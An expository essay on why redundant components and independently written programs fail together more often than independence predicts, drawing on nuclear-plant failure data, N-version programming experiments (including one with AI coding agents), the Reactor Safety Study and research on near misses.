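Copies of a program share all its flaws, so engineers sometimes ask separate teams to write different programs for the same job. In the NASA memorandum *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved that multiplying the programs' failure rates generally gives the wrong probability that they fail together, even if the teams work independently.

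Teams might write many different programs for a given task. For each input x, θ(x) is the fraction of all these possible programs that fail on it. An easy input has a θ near 0, and an input on which half of them fail has a θ of 0.5. If we pick two programs independently at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x) × θ(x), so multiplying their failure probabilities is correct for that single input.

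But nobody knows which input will come next, so the engineer needs an average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Writing E for that average, one program fails with probability E[θ] and a pair with probability E[θ²]. To compare the two, write θ as its average m plus a deviation d, which is positive for hard inputs and negative for easy ones. Then θ² = m² + 2md + d². The deviations average out to zero, which removes the middle term, and the average of d² is by definition the variance of θ. So

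E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The chance that both programs fail equals the chance that independence predicts plus the variance of the difficulty across inputs. A variance is never negative, so on average both programs in a pair fail together at least as often as independence predicts. They fail together exactly that often only if every input that can occur is equally difficult.

For example, suppose that no program fails on 90% of inputs, while each of the other 10% causes one program in ten to fail. A single program then fails on 1% of inputs (0.1 × 0.1). If failures were independent, both programs in a pair would fail on 0.01% of inputs. They both fail on 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), ten times as often, and the difference of 0.0009 is the variance in failure probability across inputs. If the first program has failed, the input must have been a hard one, so the second has a 10% chance of failing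 rather than 1%. The result is almost the same as for two pumps with β = 0.1, though here there is no flood and the teams did not copy each other.

The failures are dependent because some inputs are harder than others, not because the programs are bad. If every input caused 40% of programs to fail, the programs would be terrible but their failures would be independent. Good programs that fail only on a few strange inputs can have strongly dependent failures, and this seems the more likely case for well-tested software. Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with 27 programs found more joint failures than independence would predict.

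In this model, adding more backups can reduce failures more than it does in the beta-factor model. In the example, a third program reduces failures another tenfold, to 0.01% of inputs, provided that one correct program is enough. The failure rate has a lower limit above zero only if some inputs make every program fail.

With majority voting, adding programs makes a wrong result more likely on inputs where most programs fail. If 60% of all programs fail on an input, a majority of three fails on it 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%. Eckhardt and Lee constructed cases in which seven programs do better than any larger number.

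They had almost no data on real difficulty, so they invented plausible distributions to see how large the effect could be. In one, a single program failed on two inputs in 10,000. Five programs with majority voting reduced failures about a hundredfold, but would have reduced them more than 100,000-fold if the programs failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 programs, instead of the five needed under independence.

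These results are averages over many possible pairs of programs. A particular pair may never fail on the same input, and another may share every fault. So the theorem shows that nobody can assume independence for a new pair, but it doesn't show how dependent that pair is.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that other researchers have extended this reasoning beyond software. The "input" could be the air a pitot probe flies through or a user's request to an AI filter. A dense cloud of ice crystals, for example, may be a difficult input for every manufacturer's probe.

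### Methods with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, generalized the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or different kinds of testing. Each method now has its own difficulty, θ_A(x) or θ_B(x), because an input that often defeats programs written by method A may be easy for those written by method B. The chance that one program of each kind fails on the same input is

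E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case the pair fails together less often than independent programs would.

This is harder to achieve than it sounds. Suppose that most inputs are easy for everyone and that the methods have nearly opposite weaknesses on the rest:

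| Type of input | Share of inputs | Programs by method A that fail | Programs by method B that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard mainly for A | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| Hard mainly for B | 10% | 1% | 9% |

A program of either kind fails on 1% of inputs, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 100 inputs per million. Two programs written by method A fail together on 820 per million. A mixed pair does so on 180, which is much better but still worse than independence. The covariance is positive because the same 80% of inputs are easy for both methods. If each method instead failed on 10% of its own hard inputs and on none of the other method's, the covariance would be negative and a mixed pair would never fail together.

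Littlewood and colleagues report one negative correlation, calculated from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but they call the case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming one in a real application. A more useful, though modest, result is that mixing two methods is at least as good, on average, as using either one twice, if the methods are equally reliable, their failure probabilities vary equally across inputs, and one correct program is enough. With majority voting among three programs, mixing methods can reduce reliability. Mixing can also reduce reliability if the second method is much less reliable than the first, since a poor program may fail on most of the inputs where a good one fails, and on many others.

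Diversity may also shrink after the programs are written. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, examined how debugging makes each program more reliable but may make them less diverse. For example, if both teams run the same tests, they will tend to remove the same faults and leave the ones those tests miss.

### Causes that nobody has thought of

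The parameter values in all these formulas must come from outside the mathematics. The formula can't be used to choose between a β of 0.1 and 0.01, and in the table above that choice changes the failure rate of a pair more than fivefold.

Analysts can use records of past failures to count the effects of causes they don't fully understand. In the NRC's procedures, the common-cause terms cover any dependent failures the analyst has not modeled explicitly, so β partly allows for unforeseen failures, but only for ones similar to those already recorded. Apostolakis thought it "simply impossible" to identify every potential common-cause failure, even in a simple system, and warned that a completely new one, unique to the system, is always possible.

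He also explained why records of shared failures in one system do not apply well to another. A pump's own failures depend mostly on the pump, so data from similar pumps elsewhere are a fair guide. Shared failures depend on where the pumps stand, what feeds them and who maintains them, and these differ from plant to plant. A β estimated from other plants' generators would not have accounted for the flooding of basement switchboards at Daiichi unless a similar flood had already happened elsewhere.

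The software models have a related problem. Estimating θ for a single input would take many programs written by separate teams for the same task, but a company may be able to afford only two. For nuclear plants, Ma and colleagues report that recorded common-cause failures are becoming so rare that the parameters are getting difficult to estimate. This makes it harder for analysts to tell a β of 0.02 from one of 0.002.

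### The case for imperfect backups

Backups are still worth buying even though some failures disable them together. As in the flooded pump room example, a second pump at β = 0.1 cuts failures about ninefold, for roughly the price of the pump itself.

Littlewood and colleagues make a similar case for diverse software. If one correct program is enough, replacing one of two identical programs with a different one cannot make the system less reliable, assuming whatever combines their outputs works perfectly. In every controlled experiment they knew of, systems with several different programs were more reliable on average than single programs. Perfecting one program also brings diminishing returns, because testers find the frequent faults first and the rest take longer and longer to appear. So a second, imperfect program may be the cheaper way to reach a given reliability.

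The benefit can be small, though. In an example that Littlewood and colleagues invented to explain the theory, a single program fails on 0.58% of demands and both programs in a pair fail on 0.37%, so the second program prevents only about a third of the failures. If the programs failed independently, both would fail on about 0.003% of demands.

Imperfect backups are worth having, but if two programs each fail once in 1,000 demands, engineers can't multiply those rates and assume that the pair will fail together only once in a million. They have to test the pair itself, which is expensive. To be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, they need about 4,600 realistic tests without a failure, and for once in 10,000 they need about 46,000.

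Engineers can also use the formula to compare possible improvements. With two pumps and β = 0.1, adding a third pump in the same room would prevent about 7% of the remaining failures, while moving one of the two pumps to a place the same flood rarely reaches could prevent about 80%.

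## Plant records and software experiments

The numbers used in formulas for joint failure of pumps, valves and generators come mostly from nuclear plants, where records of shared failures go back to 1980. For software, the numbers come from experiments in which many programmers, or lately many AI systems, write the same program and researchers count how often the versions fail on the same input.

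### How analysts count shared failures

Idaho National Laboratory (INL) maintains the main American database for the NRC. Its analysts read failure reports that plants have sent to the NRC or to INPO and pick out the common-cause failures. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, list four conditions that an event has to meet:

- Two or more components in the same system at the same plant failed or deteriorated.
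- They did so close enough together that the system might not have done its job.
- One cause explains all the failures, and a coupling factor exposes the rest of the group to it.
- The cause was not a failure of equipment outside the components' defined boundary.

Few events are "complete", meaning that every component in the group failed outright, at about the same time, and from a cause they definitely shared. If the cause only weakened some components, or they failed some time apart, analysts divide the event into fractions. In an example from Ma and Kvarfordt, an event in a group of three components counts as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double and 0.01 of a triple. Those weights would be right if one component had failed and each of the other two had a one-in-ten chance of failing with it (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81).

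Analysts also convert events from groups of one size to groups of another, which takes some guesswork. For 2006 to 2020, the database has one common-cause event in which diesel generators failed to start, counted as the failure of both generators in a pair. To convert it to a group of four, analysts assume that each of the other two generators would have had a 50% chance of failing too. Until 2003 the recommended assumption was 85%. At 50%, the event counts as a quarter of a double failure, half of a triple and a quarter of a quadruple. The published estimate for all four generators failing to start is therefore based on a quarter of an event that involved two generators.

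The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency runs a counterpart, the International Common-Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE), through which member countries pool their records. It is most useful to countries with few reactors. Most South Korean risk studies, for example, had used generic values until *Estimation of the Alpha Factor Parameters for the Emergency Diesel Generators* used ICDE data to estimate values for the generators at one reactor. ICDE gives its members only the information they need to estimate the parameters, so they can't easily check how another country's analysts coded an event.

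### Estimates for generators, pumps and valves

These are some of Ma and Kvarfordt's estimates for American plants from 2006 to 2020. The fourth column is α₂ for a pair, the share of failure events in which both components fail:

| Component and failure | Common-cause events | Independent failures | Both of a pair fail | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators, failure to start | 1 | 153 | 0.8% | 0.1–2.2% |
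| Diesel generators, failure to keep running | 3 | 182 | 1.4% | 0.2–3.3% |
| Motor-driven pumps, failure to start | 4 | 340 | 1.1% | 0.2–2.6% |
| Main steam isolation valves (boiling-water reactors), failure to close | 3 | 9 | 1.9% | 0.01–7.3% |

Ma and Kvarfordt use these same percentages as the value of β for a pair of components. Counting each joint event as two component failures, as in the earlier pump example, roughly doubles the percentages.

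The ranges are wide because there are few events. The three valve events were also so mild that, after weighting, they add up to about a hundredth of one real double failure. The estimate for a pair is higher for some other valves. It is 4.8% when air-operated valves in the backup feedwater system fail to open, and 3.1% for power-operated relief valves.

Traveling screens, the moving filters that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water, have the highest common-cause failure figures. When extreme conditions clog one screen in a pair, the other also clogs in 15% of events. In groups of four, all four clog in 2.5% of events. The screens draw from the same river or sea, so weed or ice can reach all of them.

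With so little data, the estimates depend heavily on the starting value. Analysts begin with a typical value for all kinds of component, currently 2.05% for a pair, and adjust it using recorded failures. In the first version of the 2020 estimates, the figure for turbine-driven pumps in the backup feedwater system was 0.57%. Ma and Kvarfordt then found that the data included plants with only one such pump, which cannot have a common-cause failure. Once they excluded those plants, no failures of any kind remained, and the estimate rose to the starting value of 2.05%, even though no pump had become less reliable.

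Ma and colleagues have since worked out separate starting values and recommend using them in the next update, planned for 2026 with data through 2025. The values for pumps and generators are 40–70% lower than the general one, and those for strainers are two to three times higher.

### Causes and the downward trend

Design problems, including construction and manufacturing errors, caused the most common-cause events between 2006 and 2020, followed by human error and the environment. But many of those events were partial. Among complete events, the environment was the leading cause, slightly ahead of human error and design, and the leading coupling factor, ahead of shared design and shared maintenance. Environmental causes are therefore less common but more likely to disable the whole group. Ma and colleagues found the same for pumps that fail to start, where the estimate for a pair is about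 1.1% for all causes together and 3.5% for environmental causes.

Common-cause failures have become much rarer:

| Period | All common-cause events | Per year | Complete events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 33 | 25 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21 | 23 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 16 | 14 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 9 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 | 13 | 3 | 2 |

The share of failures that strike both members of a pair seems to have dropped along with the count. The general starting value for this share was 4.1% when analysts based it on data from 1991–2005 and 2.05% when they based it on data from 1997–2015. The falling count alone doesn't prove that backups have become more independent, because ordinary failures may have fallen as well. Plant owners can reasonably take some credit, since better maintenance is the defense that analysts most often identify as suitable for preventing these events.

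### Events missing from the counts

These figures include none of the three accidents described earlier. The Browns Ferry fire happened in 1975, before the records begin, and the other two happened outside American nuclear plants. But even an identical accident at an American plant might barely change the estimates.

Generators 2B and 4B at Fukushima Daiichi still worked, but flooded switchgear kept them from supplying power. Under the fourth condition, analysts would probably not count this as a common-cause failure of the generators, because the fault lay outside them. The rule is sensible because risk analysts normally model floods and fires separately and would otherwise count them twice. But a manager who takes the 1% figure for diesel generators as the chance of losing both is leaving out the risk of a flood.

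The database also records events one reactor at a time, although the tsunami disabled AC power at five reactors. Analysts usually model common-cause failures only among components in one system, which the NRC attributes to limits in the data. INL plans to look across whole sites for events involving diesel generators, service water pumps, and the strainers and screens that protect the water supply. Some analysts expect the existing figures to be too pessimistic for equipment at different reactors, because that equipment usually has less in common. They are probably right about failures caused by a worn part or a bad repair, but much less so about failures caused by a tsunami.

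Finally, analysts discard old data. Successive updates used data starting from 1985, 1991, 1997 and 2006, because shared failures had been much more frequent in earlier years. Older data is a poor guide to how often pumps wear out under today's maintenance, so dropping it makes the estimates more representative. But better maintenance doesn't make floods or earthquakes rarer, and a shorter record is more likely to miss them. A disaster that strikes somewhere in the country once every 50 years on average has about a 74% chance of not appearing in any given 15-year period.

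### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Engineers began using separately written programs as backups before anyone had properly tested whether they fail independently. The Airbus A310 had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used two for signals around Gothenburg. Some earlier experimenters had treated any answer that two programs agreed on as correct, so they could not have noticed when both made the same mistake.

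In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification for part of an antimissile system. Each program had to read radar data, check 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and determine whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and could not discuss the project. Each program then had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that testing wouldn't remove the same mistakes from all of them.

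The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program counted as failing on an input if any of its 241 outputs was wrong. The researchers estimated that a million unusual radar events would take about 20 years to occur in real use.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. Of these, 551 caused exactly two programs to fail, 343 caused three to fail, and two caused eight to fail.

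Some failures would overlap by chance, so Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate how many overlaps to expect if the programs failed independently. The expected number is about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the data. The standard deviation is the square root of that number, about 11, so the actual count was 100 standard deviations above the expected one. A gap of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

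In the published counts, a program failed on about 700 inputs on average, and two programs picked at random failed together on about 13. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together on fewer than one. A second program was still a great help as a backup, but it failed on nearly 2% of the inputs where the first failed, instead of about 0.05%.

One shared mistake was in testing whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle the points make at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they lie on a line, but more than one student checked for only one of these values. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson blamed an incomplete understanding of geometry and said the specification was clear.

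Writing the programs at different universities did not prevent shared mistakes, since every shared mistake in the preliminary analysis appeared at both. Experience did not prevent them either. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

### The dispute over Knight and Leveson's method

Algirdas Avižienis, a UCLA computer scientist and a leading advocate of the technique, rejected the result, as did several of his former students. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

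The main objection was that the experiment had measured careless programming. Avižienis wrote that the results reflected a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". He thought that a rigorous process, with strict rules for isolating teams and communicating with them, would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. In his own group's experiment, six teams wrote programs in six languages. The 82 faults they removed before acceptance included only one identical pair, and the 11 found later included one more.

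Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment that had published failure rates. They added that the six-language study counted faults, whereas a voting system depends on whether programs fail on the same input. In their own experiment, four programs wrongly compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight inputs. In other cases, programs failed together because of faults that looked unrelated. Counting identical faults could therefore overstate or understate how often programs fail together.

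Another objection deserves more credit than Knight and Leveson gave it. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the programs make similar errors, since the voter can detect when all three answers differ. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no answer has failed too. That is true of a program that has to keep an aircraft flying, but a detected disagreement was fairly safe in the Swedish signals, which turned red when their two programs disagreed, and in the A310's flap system, which disconnected.

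The best evidence on the main objection is an experiment led by NASA, in which programmers at four universities wrote 20 programs. Its development method was close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. Its results, in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also contradicted independence, according to the reply. Careful development can reduce the number of failures, but no experiment had shown that it makes the remaining ones independent. The argument continued anyway. Fifteen years later, Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still described fault correlation as debatable. (Lyu was another of the former students.)

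Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this one problem, which is a narrower claim than people often attribute to them. They wrote that the technique might still reach the required reliability with more programs.

### Programs written by AI coding agents

AI has made it cheap to write a program 27 times. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They had 23 AI models from several companies, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen, each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200-case test and were then run on a million random inputs.

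Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The failures came from a few mistakes that recurred across models and languages. Shape of Code found 426 shared failures among the Pascal programs and 424 each among the Python and Rust programs. These nearly identical totals suggest that mostly the same inputs caused failures in all three languages, so changing the language added little useful diversity.

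Ron and colleagues also tested every possible group of three programs with majority voting. The results can be set beside the earlier experiments for which Knight and Leveson's reply gives figures:

| Experiment | Programs | One program fails (per million inputs) | Majority of three fails (per million) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 700 | 40 | about 18-fold |
| NASA | 20 | 6,000 | 200 | 30-fold |
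| Kelly (UCLA) | 18 | 270,000 | 200,000 | 1.4-fold |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 387 | 131 | 3-fold |

(Kelly used only 100 inputs and may have chosen difficult ones.)

The AI-written programs were more reliable than the students' programs but gained much less from voting. If they had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on fewer than one input in a million. About 68% of the groups never failed, while the rest failed on about 416 inputs on average, slightly more than a single program. Voting apparently failed only when two of the three programs shared a mistake, and it gave those groups no benefit.

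Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that the technique is useful with coding agents. It is useful for someone who picks three programs at random, since about two in three such groups are flawless. But they can't tell from the programs' agreement whether their group is flawless, because programs that share a mistake also agree.

Knight and Leveson thought that the specification had caused none of the shared mistakes they examined, whereas Ron and colleagues trace many failures to hard or ambiguous parts of it. The reference programs may explain some of the difference. Ron and colleagues wrote a new one and checked it with 82 tests. If it follows one reading of an unclear sentence and many of the AI models' programs follow another, all of those programs fail together. In a real missile system, a shared misreading would be as dangerous as a shared bug, but the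 remedy is to rewrite the unclear sentence.

The models also learned from overlapping training data, which Ron and colleagues list as a possible distortion. The 1986 paper printed the full specification and described some of the mistakes, so some models may have seen both. This could make their programs better than they would be on a new problem, and it is another thing the models have in common.

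### Shared software faults in digital plant controls

Nuclear regulators faced the problem of shared software faults when plants began replacing analog controls with digital ones. In 1979 the NRC published an early assessment of whether one digital protection system had enough diversity and separation between its layers to withstand a shared software failure. The NRC has treated software defects as beyond the design basis since a 1993 decision by its commissioners. That same year, its staff set out how applicants should assess the diversity of their systems.

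The NRC staff's draft guidance of May 2020, on which Scarola commented, does not require a β for software. An applicant first tries to show that the design prevents a common-cause failure or limits its effects. If that isn't possible, the applicant assumes the failure happens and analyzes what the plant would do. The analysis covers software that fails to act when needed and software that acts when it shouldn't, for instance by opening a valve.

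Under the draft, the consequences had to stay within the plant's normal design limits. Scarola objected that this was too strict for an event beyond the design basis and proposed looser criteria, such as keeping the core coolable and the containment intact. He has a point about consistency, but the looser criteria leave less margin for mistakes in the analysis.

It makes sense to assume the failure occurs, because nobody has a trustworthy number for how often it does. According to Ma and colleagues, the NRC asked INL in fiscal year 2024 to explore whether operating records could supply one, and the study was still under way in July 2026. They distinguish two problems that people tend to confuse. In the first, which is a common-cause failure in the usual sense, redundant channels fail together because they run the same faulty program. In the second, one digital system controls several pieces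 of equipment and disables them all when it fails. They think analysts should trace the second kind through the plant's wiring and logic instead of accounting for it with a β, and that the rules on diversity mainly address this second kind.

### How the records and experiments compare

Plant records and software experiments give similar figures for ordinary components. In the 1986 experiment, a second program failed on nearly 2% of the inputs on which the first failed. In a pair of diesel generators or motor-driven pumps, the second fails in roughly 2–3% of the cases in which the first does, counting each joint event as two failures. With that much dependence, a backup can reduce failures by a factor of at most about 40 to 60, however reliable the two components are.

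The match is partly a coincidence, since the figure varies widely within each kind of evidence. It is far higher for traveling screens in extreme conditions. For the AI-written programs, the voting results imply that a second program failed on somewhere between 11% and 34% of the inputs on which the first failed. An engineer without data on a particular pair of backups could reasonably start from a few percent. They would need a strong argument to go much lower, and should go higher if one event or one misunderstanding could easily affect both.

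Experiments can isolate one factor at a time, as the comparison of programming languages did. But the programs in the 1986 experiment were at most about 1,000 lines long, and both experiments used the same problem. The plant records cover equipment in real use, with the corrosion, debris and bad repairs that an experimenter might not think to include.

Neither kind of evidence can reveal a mistake that everyone has made and no test has exposed. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that they would not have noticed a fault shared by all 27 programs and the reference program. At a plant, the equivalent mistake is a flood estimate that is too low. The generators at Fukushima Daiichi could have started on every test for 40 years without adding a flood-related failure to any database.

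## Why backups raised confidence more than they raised safety

A backup for a pump or a generator cuts failures by a factor of perhaps 40 to 60 at best, but engineers, regulators and managers have often counted on much more. There are four main explanations. Analysts multiplied small probabilities and trusted the result. Managers took near misses as proof that the safeguards worked. People checked less carefully because someone or something else was also checking. And whole industries came to regard the safety of their designs as settled. Each has some evidence behind it, but none explains all three accidents.

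### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated nuclear power, wanted to know how likely a reactor was to melt down. Too few accidents had happened to estimate this from past events. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, proposed calculating it from the reactor's components. His team would list the chains of failures that could lead to a meltdown, estimate a probability for each link, multiply the probabilities along each chain and add the results. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC official, supported the plan but had misgivings. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he wondered, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

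The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Rasmussen and usually known as WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites.

The team allowed for the possibility that backups would fail together, using what it called bounding techniques in an appendix on "common mode failures." If two pumps each fail once in 100 demands, the chance that both fail on the same demand is between one in 10,000 (if their failures are independent) and one in 100 (if they are completely dependent). When no data showed where the true value lay between these bounds, an analyst could use their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is one in 1,000.

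For these pumps the method gives the same answer as a β of 0.1, which is quite cautious. But it makes pairs of more reliable components look more independent, even though a flood would disable a reliable pump as surely as an unreliable one. If each component fails with probability q, the method puts the probability that both fail at √(q² × q), so the chance that the second fails when the first has is √q. That is one in 10 for a pump that fails once in 100 demands, and one in 100 for a pump that fails once in 10,000.

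The Browns Ferry fire broke out between the August 1974 draft and the October 1975 final report, so the team added an analysis of it. They estimated that such fires raised the chance of a core melt by about a fifth, or roughly one in 100,000 per reactor-year. American power reactors had by then run for a few hundred reactor-years and had one such fire, so the estimate implies that the operators had a better than 99% chance of saving the core. That seems high, given that they depended for hours on a pump meant for the control rods.

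The Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff had already set out reservations about the method in *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974). The NRC later asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis for an outside review, which the group delivered in September 1978 as the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). According to the NRC's summary, the reviewers could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they believed the error bounds were "greatly understated". They blamed inadequate data, questionable statistics and an inability to quantify common-cause failures. They also found the Reactor Safety Study so unclear that it had crippled many attempts at peer review.

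Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that his group had commended the methodology and had no reason to think that Rasmussen had understated the risk itself. In January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

Later estimates diverged widely. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defends the position of the American utilities' research institute, argues that the study's figures were at most four times too optimistic and most likely quite pessimistic. The 1982 study of accident precursors by Minarick and Kukielka estimated a rate 34 to 90 times higher than Rasmussen's, but that estimate may have been far too high. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, Browns Ferry ranked second to Three Mile Island among the 52 events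 the precursor study rated significant. The size of the disagreement supports the Lewis group's complaint about the error bounds, though it doesn't show who was right about the risk.

So the calculation was misleading mainly in its precision. But it can't explain much about the three accidents, because the NRC published the study after the Browns Ferry fire, and TEPCO chose the height of Fukushima Daiichi from a tide record without multiplying any probabilities.

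### Reliability that nobody can test

Airliner regulators want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. That is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can demonstrate it by testing. But a manufacturer can show that a single channel fails less than about once in 32,000 hours, which is under four years. If the aircraft has two such channels and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is less than about one in a billion. The manufacturer is then relying on the assumption of independence in place of more than 100,000 years of testing.

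Backups make equipment more reliable, but they also let engineers put a number on reliability that nobody can measure. John Downer, a sociologist who studies how regulators assess technology, thinks this is central to why engineers value redundancy. In *When Failure is an Option* (2009), he calls redundancy a "design paradigm" that shapes how regulators interpret every complex technical system. He argues that ambiguities in the idea of redundancy lead regulators to mispredict how it will work in practice.

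Modern airliners are a problem for this argument because they are extremely reliable. Downer (2016), in *The Aviation Paradox*, accepts this and asks why people can know it about jetliners but not about reactors. He answers that the knowledge comes from experience in service, not from calculation. Airlines fly thousands of similar aircraft for decades, investigators study the crashes, and manufacturers change their designs slowly enough for the lessons to carry over. There are far fewer reactors, and they differ more from one another.

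This persuasively explains why engineers would want to assume independence, but it is weaker evidence that they believed it. The A330's designers, for example, had planned for several probes icing up together, but they expected too much of the pilots. The pitot incidents before flight 447 were also service experience, but such experience helps only if it reaches someone who will act on it.

### Near misses that look like successes

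Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested whether people learn from events in which only chance prevented a failure. Students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose mission succeeded, narrowly escaped failure, or failed, depending on the version. Participants rated the manager whose mission narrowly escaped failure about as highly as the one whose mission succeeded. They rated the manager whose mission failed differently from both.

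In a second set of studies, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. Those who knew of earlier near misses perceived less risk and were more likely to choose the riskier option, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that people sense danger through associations but estimate probability by applying rules, so one can change without the other.

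When an incident ends safely, it would be rational to lower the estimated probability of disaster a little. Suppose someone considers it equally likely that a certain kind of incident ends in disaster one time in 10 or one time in 1,000. The average risk per incident is about 5.05%, and one safe outcome lowers it only to about 4.8%. If the person had not known that such incidents happened at all, learning of one should make them more worried.

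The pitot decisions partly fit the experiments. Airbus received reports of sixteen incidents that ended safely and left its hazard rating unchanged, much as the participants approved of a lucky manager. But the records do not show how safe anyone at Airbus or the European regulator felt. Both relied on a written procedure that they thought crews were following, and even an anxious official could have made that mistake.

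The head of Air Caraïbes drew the opposite conclusion from two such incidents and replaced the probes on his whole fleet. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines why near misses make some people bolder and others more careful. It distinguishes "resilient" near misses, in which the safeguards seem to have worked, from "vulnerable" ones, in which only luck prevented an accident. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* points out that these are mostly two ways of seeing the same event. Airbus saw systems that had worked as designed, while Air Caraïbes apparently saw a near-accident.

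Near misses sometimes make people more cautious, so AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, goes too far in calling the research "unequivocal" that people are much more likely to find them reassuring than alarming. *Time-Varying Risk Aversion?* tracked drivers with a phone app and found that they cut their highway use by 43% after a near-accident. A driver who has just braked hard has felt the danger, whereas an engineer at a manufacturer reads a report in which nobody got hurt.

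Evidence from airlines fits the pitot case better than the laboratory studies do. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied US commercial carriers in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016). Airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, but after near misses only if there were obvious signs of major risk, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016). Madsen said that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does, but that ones they consider benign might be "slipping through the cracks". An airspeed display that recovers within a minute or two could easily look benign.

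A near miss can be hard to interpret, even with plenty of time to think. The political scientist Scott Sagan wrote of a "catch 22 of close calls", a phrase that a paper from the Hudson Institute applies to false alarms of nuclear attack. A false alarm that does not lead to a launch may show that the system catches its errors, or only that it produces them. To decide which, an investigator has to find out what stopped the sequence of events and whether it would be there next time. At Browns Ferry, operators improvised a way to cool the core, and other operators might not have thought of it.

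### Checking after someone else has checked

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into one done alone. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether it also happens when the partner is a robot. They had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Half worked alone, and the others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects it had found.

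The robot was a prop, and the researchers had placed the marks. They marked every defect in the first three quarters of the session but left five unmarked in the last quarter. Students working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, while students working after the robot found 3.3.

Both groups were looking for the same five defects, so the difference can't come from some defects being harder to see, as it could in the software experiments. It must come from the marks and from what the students believed about the robot. The effect on the whole inspection looks like this, if the students left the robot's correct marks in place:

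| Who inspects | Defects missed out of 96 |
|---|---|
| A student alone | about 19 |
| The robot alone | 5 |
| The robot, then a student | 1.7 |
| The robot, then a student as attentive as those working alone | 0.8 |

The second inspection still caught about two thirds of the defects the robot missed. But more than twice as many defects got through as you would expect from multiplying the two miss rates.

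Both groups of students uncovered about 90% of each image, took equally long and reported working hard, so neither group was obviously lazy. Cymek and colleagues think the students with a robot partner looked at the defects without taking them in. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because it rests on five defects and a small sample. The reported p-value of 0.029 also appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

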